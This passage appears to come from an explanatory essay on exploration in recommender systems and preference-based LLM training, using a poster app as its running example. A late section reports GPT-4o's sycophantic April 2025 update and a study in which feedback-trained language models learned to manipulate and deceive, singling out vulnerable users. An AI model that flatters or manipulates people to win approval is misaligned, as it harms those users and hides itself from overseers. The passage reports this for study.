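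Ensembles with more than ten members did little better than ten in this test. The single model and the ensemble predicted individual choices about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at the joint predictions that *The Neural Testbed* uses to compare ensembles.

The simulated rater was much noisier than one person is likely to be. When asked the same question twice, it gave the same answer only 62% of the time on average, whereas people repeat a two-point rating about 86% of the time, according to the estimate from film ratings. Dwaracherla and colleagues say that their simulator represents a pool of different raters more than a single rater. A method that works with such noisy answers might need far fewer of them from one consistent person, but the test doesn't show whether the strategies would rank in the same order.

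### When the goal changes the winner

The tests in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* used a text summarization task in which a fixed scoring model rated the summaries. They measured the quality of the replies shown to raters during learning separately from the quality of the final model. Quality during learning matters when the raters are also the users, but when a company pays people to rate, only the final model's quality matters.

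| How the program chose the pair | Replies shown during learning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Favourites of two Thompson draws | Best | Worst |
| Favourite of one Thompson draw, plus the reply whose comparison with it was most uncertain | Middle | Best |
| Most uncertain pair | Worst | Middle |

The first and last rows change places, as expected from the theory of cumulative and simple regret. Two Thompson draws usually produce two good replies, which is pleasant for the user but makes comparing them less useful for training. The combined method keeps one good reply and uses the other to learn. A poster app could do the same for the customer with one bare wall by alternating between a poster chosen by Thompson sampling and a question about the closest competing poster whose appeal is still uncertain.

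The combined method needed a fifth to a half as many comparisons as training on random pairs from the latest model. Part of that saving came from also training the language model on comparisons that the ensemble members answered themselves, which is separate from how the method chooses questions. Two rival exploration methods were less robust. One clearly helped a model with 1 billion parameters but was almost no better than random pairs at 6.9 billion.

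These results seem to conflict with those of Dwaracherla and colleagues, who found that two Thompson draws led to a better final result than the most uncertain pair. A likely reason is that their language model never changed. Many of its 100 replies were poor, and choosing pairs only for their uncertainty can waste questions on those. If the language model improves during training, most of its replies become reasonable, and resolving uncertainty about them is more useful. The poster app is closer to their test in this respect, because its catalogue is fixed.

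### An ensemble of one hundred

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, applied the most-uncertain-pair rule to a language model with 9 billion parameters. Their program at Google DeepMind works as follows:

1. The language model writes sixteen replies to a prompt, which make 120 possible pairs.
2. Each of 100 ensemble members predicts, for every pair, the probability that a rater would choose the first reply.
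3. The program calculates how much the 100 predictions vary for each pair and shows the rater the pair with the largest variance.
4. The rater's choice updates a main preference model and, separately, every ensemble member.
5. The language model learns from the main model's scores.

The ensemble affects only which questions are asked, because the main preference model alone provides the training signal. Each member has a fixed random part, as in the method of Osband and colleagues. The members share the body of the large model, so together they add less than 5% to its size.

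One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The members disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", since a choice between them wouldn't show which answer was right. They disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral.". Picking the pair with the most disagreement is the greatest-disagreement rule from the previous section. Asghari and colleagues call it information-directed exploration, but unlike Russo and Van Roy's information-directed sampling, it doesn't weigh the quality of the replies against the information gained.

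The program needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance that ordinary offline training reached with 200,000. A simulated rater, which was a larger model trained on real human feedback, made all the choices and also judged the finished models on 1,000 new prompts. A method that learned the simulator's quirks faster would therefore score higher, whether or not people shared those quirks.

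### Separating the gain from updating and the gain from exploring

The tenfold saving comes from online training and exploration together, rather than from exploration alone. In offline training, the original language model writes all the replies, and learning starts only after the rater has judged them. In online training, the language model improves after every 64 choices, so the rater judges its latest replies. Asghari and colleagues tested online training with random pairs and with pairs chosen by the ensemble, and the difference between the two results is the gain from exploration. Both versions did much better than offline training, and the one that explored did best.

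Some of the online gain came from fixing a problem with earlier online methods, which improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to each training signal, which let the model keep learning at full speed. They also tested a compromise between offline and online training that retrained the language model after every 25,600 choices. The exploring version matched offline training on 200,000 choices before this compromise would have retrained for the first time.

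The other two language-model studies isolate the effect of exploration better. Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the language model fixed and updated the preference model after each batch under every strategy, so the tenfold saving over passive selection came from choosing better pairs. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* reports a saving of two to five times relative to online training with random pairs, but this includes the benefit of the comparisons that the ensemble answered.

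Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with their method would equal a billion with offline training, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

$$1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to each method's win rate, where $n$ is the number of choices and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. A billion offline choices is 5,000 times as many as the largest number they tested. The result is also sensitive to $b$. To go from a tenfold gain at 20,000 choices to a 1,000-fold gain at a million, the exploring method's $b$ has to be about 2.2 times that of offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million choices would be about 230-fold.

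### Which strategy won, and where

| Test | Source of answers | Winner | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | Volunteers' likes and dislikes | Boltzmann exploration | One assigned target, twelve items per page, 15 pages |
| Chapelle and Li, advertisements | Simulated clicks | Thompson sampling, with exploitation not far behind | Different context in every round |
| Chapelle and Li, news | Visitors' clicks | Thompson sampling | One hour between updates |
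| Tang and colleagues, news | Visitors' clicks | Bootstrap, about level with the best-tuned rivals | Fewer than fifty articles, no earlier data |
| Tang and colleagues, advertisements | Simulated clicks | Thompson sampling with a tuned spread, just ahead of the bootstrap | 100 advertisements, no earlier data |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Simulated comparisons | Two Thompson draws | Fixed language model, only final replies count |
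| *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, during learning | Simulated comparisons | Two Thompson draws | Quality of every reply shown counts |
| *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, final model | Simulated comparisons | One Thompson draw and its most uncertain rival | Only the final model counts |
| Asghari and colleagues | Simulated comparisons | Most uncertain pair | Language model improves throughout, no Thompson sampling in the test |

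None of these experiments compared bootstrapped Thompson sampling, exploitation and pure exploration on one person's own likes and dislikes. Amazon's volunteers gave like and dislike answers, but the answers did not express their own taste. Amazon's test also included neither a bootstrap nor standard Thompson sampling. Tang and colleagues compared the bootstrap with exploitation, but used clicks from many visitors.

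The language-model tests were also on a much larger scale than a poster app. Fifty answers would fill less than two of the batches that Dwaracherla and colleagues used, and less than one of the batches in the test by Asghari and colleagues, so a poster app would have to finish learning before either program had updated its model twice. No test in the table measured whether people enjoyed the session or how many gave up because of a bad proposal, and losing people that way is the biggest risk for an app that explores.

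## What if the person gets tired, changes, or is changed by the proposals?

Most of the theory assumes that a customer keeps answering until the horizon and that their chance of liking a given poster never changes. Real customers may leave early, get bored with a style they love, or discover what they like only by looking at posters. The proposals can also change a customer's taste.

### How many odd proposals people accept

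Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, tested people's tolerance for exploration. More than 600 people chose a film to watch from a made-up streaming service. As they added films to a shortlist, a panel showed them five more, each either recommended based on the shortlist or picked at random. The number of random films ranged from none to all five across six groups.

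Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, the researchers' own summary, reports that one or two random films did not significantly change how relevant, helpful or transparent people found the recommendations. With many random films, all three ratings fell significantly and people interacted much less with the panel. Too much exploration can therefore leave a program with fewer answers to learn from.

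With about 100 people in each group, the study could have missed a small harm from one or two random films. But random films are close to a worst case, because Thompson sampling would pick films that have some chance of being favourites. The bigger difference from the poster app is that a person who sees a panel of five films can ignore an odd one, whereas an app that shows one poster at a time makes the customer judge it. The study measured satisfaction and clicks but didn't test whether people gave up on the service.

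*An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Kim, 2021) describes mixing exploratory items into a list to disguise them. The poster app could hide an odd poster among five shown at once, or it could label the odd poster as an experiment so that the customer doesn't mistake it for the app's best guess.

People also differ in how far they want to stray from their usual taste. *Exploring Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Dingjan, 2020) describes a study of 43 users of Muziekweb, the Dutch national music library, with eight in a pilot and 35 in the main experiment. The users answered a survey about how curious they were, how often they looked for something new and how well they knew each genre. The program ranked the albums in a genre by how often people borrowed them together with albums by an artist the user knew. It chose exploratory albums from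 further down this ranking for users who knew the genre well, and from a wider range for more adventurous users.

In each of three rounds, users picked the set of albums that best suited them for broadening their taste. One set followed their survey answers, another changed one setting to an extreme, and the third was random. Over 105 choices, users significantly preferred the set that followed their answers. This preference was clear when the altered setting was genre familiarity or the position of the exploratory albums. When it was the share of exploratory albums, the result narrowly missed significance (p ≈ 0.053). The albums' distance from a user's taste may matter more than the number of exploratory albums, but 35 choices per setting are too few to be sure.

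Users could also move a slider to adjust the program's prediction of how adventurous they were. Dingjan reports that they chose values significantly above the prediction, but the average was only 55, with the prediction set at 50. The reported test statistic, 32.5, fits a comparison with 0 instead of 50. The correct figure is about 3, and even that calculation treats three similar choices by the same person as independent.

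These users had volunteered through a library that encourages people to broaden their taste, so they were probably more tolerant of exploration than most. The program didn't learn from their choices during the experiment, and Dingjan didn't test whether poor recommendations made people leave.

### When a dislike can end the session

The risk that a customer will leave seems like an argument for exploitation, but it also makes finding a better style more valuable. Suppose each dislike has a 10% chance of making the customer leave, and the session has no other limit. If the customer likes a share $p$ of the posters, the expected number of likes before they leave is

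$$\frac{p}{0.1\,(1-p)}.$$

This gives 15 likes for a style with a 60% like rate and 40 for one with an 80% like rate, because the customer likes the better style more often and stays longer.

Now suppose the app knows that the customer likes 60% of maps. It has not tried abstracts, and the customer is equally likely to like 80% or 20% of them. The app could show one abstract, then continue with abstracts after a like or return to maps after a dislike. This plan would yield 23.5 likes on average, compared with 15 for showing only maps. Even if the first dislike always ended the session, the plan would average 2.1 likes, compared with 1.5 for only maps.

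The advantage depends on how much better the untried style might be. If the possible rates for abstracts are 70% and 30%, the plan yields 16.1 likes instead of 15 when a dislike has a 10% chance of ending the session, and 1.4 instead of 1.5 when the first dislike always ends it. An app with impatient customers should therefore test only styles that could be much better than the current favourite. If people forgive a bad poster more readily after several good ones, the app should also start with a few safe choices.

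### Boredom with a favourite

A person may reject something they love because they have just had it. *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zvi and Kaminka, 2026) studies this problem for ElliQ, a home robot for older people. ElliQ can propose about 150 activities, such as games, conversations and health check-ins. After each acceptance it can propose another, and the first refusal ends the session.

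In their model, each activity has a boredom threshold $t$ and an acceptance rate $q$. The person always refuses the activity until more than $t$ sessions have passed since the robot last proposed it, and then accepts it with probability $q$.

Ordinary Thompson sampling goes wrong when a person tires of repeated proposals, because it proposes favourites most often. Suppose a person accepts drawing 90% of the time if more than three sessions have passed since it was last proposed, and otherwise refuses it. If the robot proposes drawing in every session, the person refuses it every time after the first, and the estimated acceptance rate drops towards zero.

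Zvi and Kaminka's program learns the threshold before it learns the acceptance rate. The simpler of their two versions works like this for each activity:

1. It assumes at first that the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 14 sessions.
2. It proposes the activity after a gap within that range and records whether the person accepts.
3. After five proposals at the same gap, it checks the acceptance rate. If the rate is below 5%, it concludes that the gap is too short and raises the lower limit. Otherwise, it reduces the upper limit.
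4. Once the limits are one session apart, it stops proposing the activity too soon and uses Thompson sampling to learn how much the person likes it.

One acceptance in five proposals is enough to pass the 5% test. But a person who accepts a well-rested activity only 30% of the time will refuse it five times in a row with probability 17% ($0.7^5$). The program would then misclassify the person's low interest as boredom.

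The researchers simulated 117 users whose preferences came from ElliQ's records. They tested two kinds of boredom, one that requires a minimum gap between proposals and one that limits the number of proposals in a 14-session window.

| Kind of boredom | Accepted activities per session, Thompson sampling alone | With learned thresholds | Average sessions needed to learn the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
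| Minimum gap | 2.49 | 4.58 | 562 |
| Limited number | 5.22 | 7.08 | 1,009 |

The gains are large, but they were measured over the last 500 of 3,000 sessions, after the program had finished learning. At two sessions a day, 562 sessions take more than nine months. The simulated users behaved exactly as the program assumed, and the researchers drew most of their thresholds at random. Prior knowledge can shorten the learning. For one simulated user, the average learning time fell from 519 sessions to 299 when the program started with a narrower range around the true threshold and tested well-liked activities first.

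In a test with 34 real users, the robot combined an optimistic bandit method with boredom limits that the company had set in advance. The acceptance rate rose from 61% after two weeks to 68.9% after eight, compared with 64.7% for the company's existing rules. Those rules also had boredom limits, so the comparison doesn't show how much the limits helped.

The poster app never repeats a poster, but ten botanical prints in a row could still become tedious. Fifty rounds are too few to learn a threshold for each style, so a fixed rule, such as showing at most three posters of the same style in a row, is more practical.

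### Tired customers

A tired customer likes every poster less. Stanford's *Inversion*, a textbook chapter, treats fatigue as part of a wider "inversion problem", in which the same behaviour can come from different states of mind. In its main example, a program learns from scientists' reviews of one another's papers. A professor with time to spare writes 800 words, while an equally expert junior researcher writes 400 at midnight. If the program treats length as a sign of expertise, it will mostly learn which reviewers have free time.

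The poster app can make a similar mistake. In the earlier logistic example, an old map in muted colours scored 1.3, which gave it a 79% chance of a like. If a tired customer scores every poster one point lower, the chance drops to 57%. Late in the session, Thompson sampling is mostly showing the current favourites, so they receive most of the dislikes caused by tiredness.

The designer can add the poster's position in the session as another feature of the model. The model can then separate a general drop in likes due to tiredness from the customer's taste in styles, provided the app shows some posters of each style both early and late. If it shows maps only at the end, the designer can't tell from the answers whether the customer is tired or dislikes maps.

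### Forgetting old answers

A customer's taste may also change permanently. Suppose the customer likes 16 of the first 20 maps, then loses interest and likes only 20% of later ones. If the app started with one artificial like and one artificial dislike, its estimate is 77% when the change happens. The estimate then takes about 20 more maps to fall to 50%, the level of an untried style.

Russo and colleagues describe two remedies in their tutorial. A sliding window keeps only the most recent answers. Discounting multiplies the weight of every real answer by $1-\gamma$ in each round, so old answers fade, while the starting distribution keeps its full weight. In the example, the estimate falls to 50% after about five more maps with a window of ten answers, and after about six with $\gamma = 0.1$.

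Forgetting also restores uncertainty about styles that the app has stopped showing. After twenty rounds with $\gamma = 0.1$, an answer has only 12% of its original weight. If the app stopped showing abstracts long ago, their estimate moves back towards Beta(1,1), and Thompson sampling eventually selects one again.

These repeated tests are wasteful if the customer's taste hasn't changed. Suppose the customer likes 80% of botanical prints, and their discounted estimate has settled near Beta(9,3). If the app has fully discounted its past answers about maps, maps get a higher random draw than botanical prints 25% of the time. If the app showed maps that often, and the customer liked 60% of them, it would lose about 2.5 likes over fifty posters. Taste is less likely to change within a single session than over months, so the app might discount answers between visits instead of between posters.

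Both methods work with the bootstrap. For a sliding window, the app resamples only the recent answers, but it still needs artificial data because all the real answers about a style may drop out of the window. For discounting, the app multiplies each answer's random weight by its discount. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and one style shown continuously, the discounted weights add up to 10, but the fits vary only about as much as with 19 equally weighted answers. The bootstrap therefore explores less than Thompson sampling with discounted Beta distributions, and a designer who expects frequent changes may need to add more variation.

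### People who are still learning what they like

Old answers can mislead if the person was still discovering their taste, whereas discounting assumes that the answers were right when the person gave them. In the earlier model of Yao and colleagues, a person who is still discovering their taste has an estimate for each category, with a margin of error that shrinks with experience. They reject something only if it is clearly worse than something else they have tried, meaning that the most favourable estimate for its category is no better than the least favourable estimate for another.

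This makes the person very patient. Suppose the average enjoyment of two categories differs by half a standard deviation. With the model's standard settings and equal experience of both, the two ranges separate only after about 380 acceptances. Until then, the person accepts both every time, so the system can't tell which one they prefer. Most people would probably start rejecting the worse one sooner.

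Another drawback of rejections in this model is that the person learns nothing from a poster they turn down. Yao and colleagues' simulations compared their method with showing every category equally often, which works very well in the long run when tastes are fixed. With 20 categories and about 4,000 proposals, showing them equally often identified the best category 48% of the time, while their method identified it in all 1,000 simulations.

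A standard method called track-and-stop did better than showing each category equally often. It was guaranteed to be right at least 99% of the time, but with five categories it was right only 95.9% of the time. The method assumed that each category had a fixed acceptance rate, so early answers misled it.

Yao and colleagues first make the repeated recommendations mentioned earlier, which give the person experience, and only then use rejections to eliminate categories. They also tested people who answer at random 10% of the time. Because a single rejection may then be a slip, the program waits for several before dropping a category. With five categories and a target of 95%, it was right 99.3% of the time after an average of 959 proposals.

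A session of fifty posters is far too short for this method, but the app can follow the same principle. It can begin with a varied set of posters, perhaps several on one page, and give those answers less weight than later ones. It can also show the first few posters again near the end to check whether the customer's judgement has changed.

### Proposals that change the person

A system can also move people towards a particular taste. *Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) analyses a system that does this deliberately. The model describes a population with two types of user, each preferring a different option. If someone likes the option they see, that option gains a supporter, and if they dislike it, the other option gains one.

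Suppose half of a shop's visitors prefer maps and half prefer botanical prints. Map lovers like 90% of maps and 40% of botanical prints. Botanical print lovers like 70% of botanical prints and 60% of maps. The shop knows all this and recognizes each visitor's type on arrival.

To find where the population ends up, let $d_1$ be the chance that a map lover's answer adds a supporter of botanical prints, and let $d_2$ be the chance that a botanical lover's answer adds a supporter of maps. The share $z$ of map lovers stops changing when the two flows balance:

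$$z\,d_1 = (1-z)\,d_2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z = \frac{d_2}{d_1+d_2}.$$

If the shop shows everyone their preferred style, $d_1$ is 0.1 and $d_2$ is 0.3, so the share of map lovers approaches 75%. If it shows everyone maps, $d_2$ rises to 0.6 and the share approaches 86%.

| What the shop shows | Map lovers at the start | Map lovers eventually | Like rate at the start | Like rate eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
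| Each visitor's preferred style | 50% | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| Only maps | 50% | 86% | 75% | 86% |

The like rate rises in both cases because visitors become easier to please, although the shop has learned nothing. Showing only maps even ends with a slightly higher like rate than giving people what they prefer. An analyst who saw only the rising rate might wrongly conclude that the shop was getting better at predicting taste.

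A system designed to steer people toward one option may sometimes do better by showing them another. Nadkarni and colleagues prove that, to increase the number of map lovers, the shop should show maps to a map lover only if that person's like rates for the two styles add up to more than 100%. Suppose map lovers liked only 50% of maps and 20% of botanical prints. Showing them botanical prints would then gain more support for maps, because they would dislike 80% of the prints and each dislike would count in favour of maps. The shop can also use a form of Thompson sampling to learn the like rates while it steers people.

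The change can be slow. If the initial population counts as ten people and each answer adds one, showing everyone their preferred style raises the share of map lovers from 50% to about 63% over fifty visits. In the paper's other version, each answer can convert an existing person instead of adding one, so the population stays the same size and later answers have as much influence as earlier ones.

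The model describes a population, so applying it to one customer means treating the shares as that customer's leanings. It also assumes that every like strengthens a preference, whereas boredom would weaken it. To detect influence, a shop could show random posters to a small group of customers and compare changes in their taste over time with changes in other customers' taste. This would show whether the app was influencing people, but not whether the influence was good for them.

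### Systems trained on approval

Chatbots make influence harder to detect because training changes what they write. A system that recommends posters can only flatter the customer with a poster already in the catalogue, but a language model can learn to write flattery if people reward it with a thumbs-up.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

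OpenAI did not blame the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, and it regarded a thumbs-down as a useful sign that something had gone wrong. The new model had done well in tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but a test that measures approval can't show that a model has become too good at winning approval. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

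Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the same incentive with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to get positive feedback, and the models reliably learned manipulative or deceptive tactics. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognize and target those users while behaving well with everyone else.

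This kind of targeting barely shows up in average approval. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable to manipulation. An honest reply pleases 70% of either group, while a manipulative one pleases 90% of the vulnerable users and 30% of the rest. Giving everyone the manipulative reply would lower approval to 31%, so training would discourage it. Giving it only to the vulnerable users would raise approval from 70% to 70.4%. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out bad replies. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

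In both cases, the system is trained on pooled answers from many users, so one person's approval affects the replies others receive. A poster app that learns only one customer's taste can't spread a mistake this way, but it can still confuse a pleasing proposal with a good one. Better exploration won't correct that, because exploration reduces uncertainty about what the person will approve of. If approval is the wrong goal, the system needs other evidence, such as expert reviews or the person's report a week later on whether the advice helped.

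### What a like leaves out

Even a sincere answer doesn't include a reason. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that a person may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they want to check whether it is true. In his example, someone reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results. The results are reassuring, but the person's feed may keep showing stories about the illness.

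A like is a clearer signal than watching to the end, but it also doesn't show the person's reason. A customer may like a poster as a joke, as a gift for someone else or as something to look at once. The app would need to make different proposals in each case, but it records the same answer.

One remedy is to ask the person for a reason. In October 2026, Meta introduced controls on Facebook that let people describe in plain language what they want to see. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that Facebook may also ask follow-up questions when someone marks a post as "Interested" or "Not interested", so the person can explain in their own words what they liked or disliked. Meta promises to update the recommendations in real time. Such explanations could solve the earlier problem of the bright modern map, where a dislike didn't show whether the customer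 objected to the subject, the colours or the period.

How useful a written instruction is depends on how the system responds to it. According to Trattner, Meta combines people's instructions with its existing signals. TikTok says its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely. Trattner asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with the person's later behaviour, and argues that a system should not rebuild an interest the person has explicitly rejected.

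Suppose the poster app's customer has liked 16 of 20 maps and then writes "no more maps". If the app records this as one more dislike, its estimate for maps falls only from 77% to 74%, and it will probably keep showing them. If it forgets the answers about maps and treats them as an untried style, Thompson sampling will soon test them again. If it discounts old answers, the instruction will lose its effect over time, even if it starts with a large weight. To obey the instruction, the app has to store it separately from the answers and remove maps from the pool before choosing a proposal.

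People may mean different things by such a request. Trattner distinguishes between showing a topic less often, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. He argues that a pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the person changes it, while a request for "less" can remain adaptable. The app should also explain how it has interpreted a request, because "no more maps" might mean no more subway maps. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors likewise recommend that feedback have lasting effects.

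Written controls can't replace likes and dislikes. People don't always describe their taste accurately, like the customer in the earlier example who says they like maps but rejects most of them, and Trattner notes that some people never open the settings. A sensible approach is to use written controls to limit what the app may show, and likes and dislikes to choose among the remaining posters.
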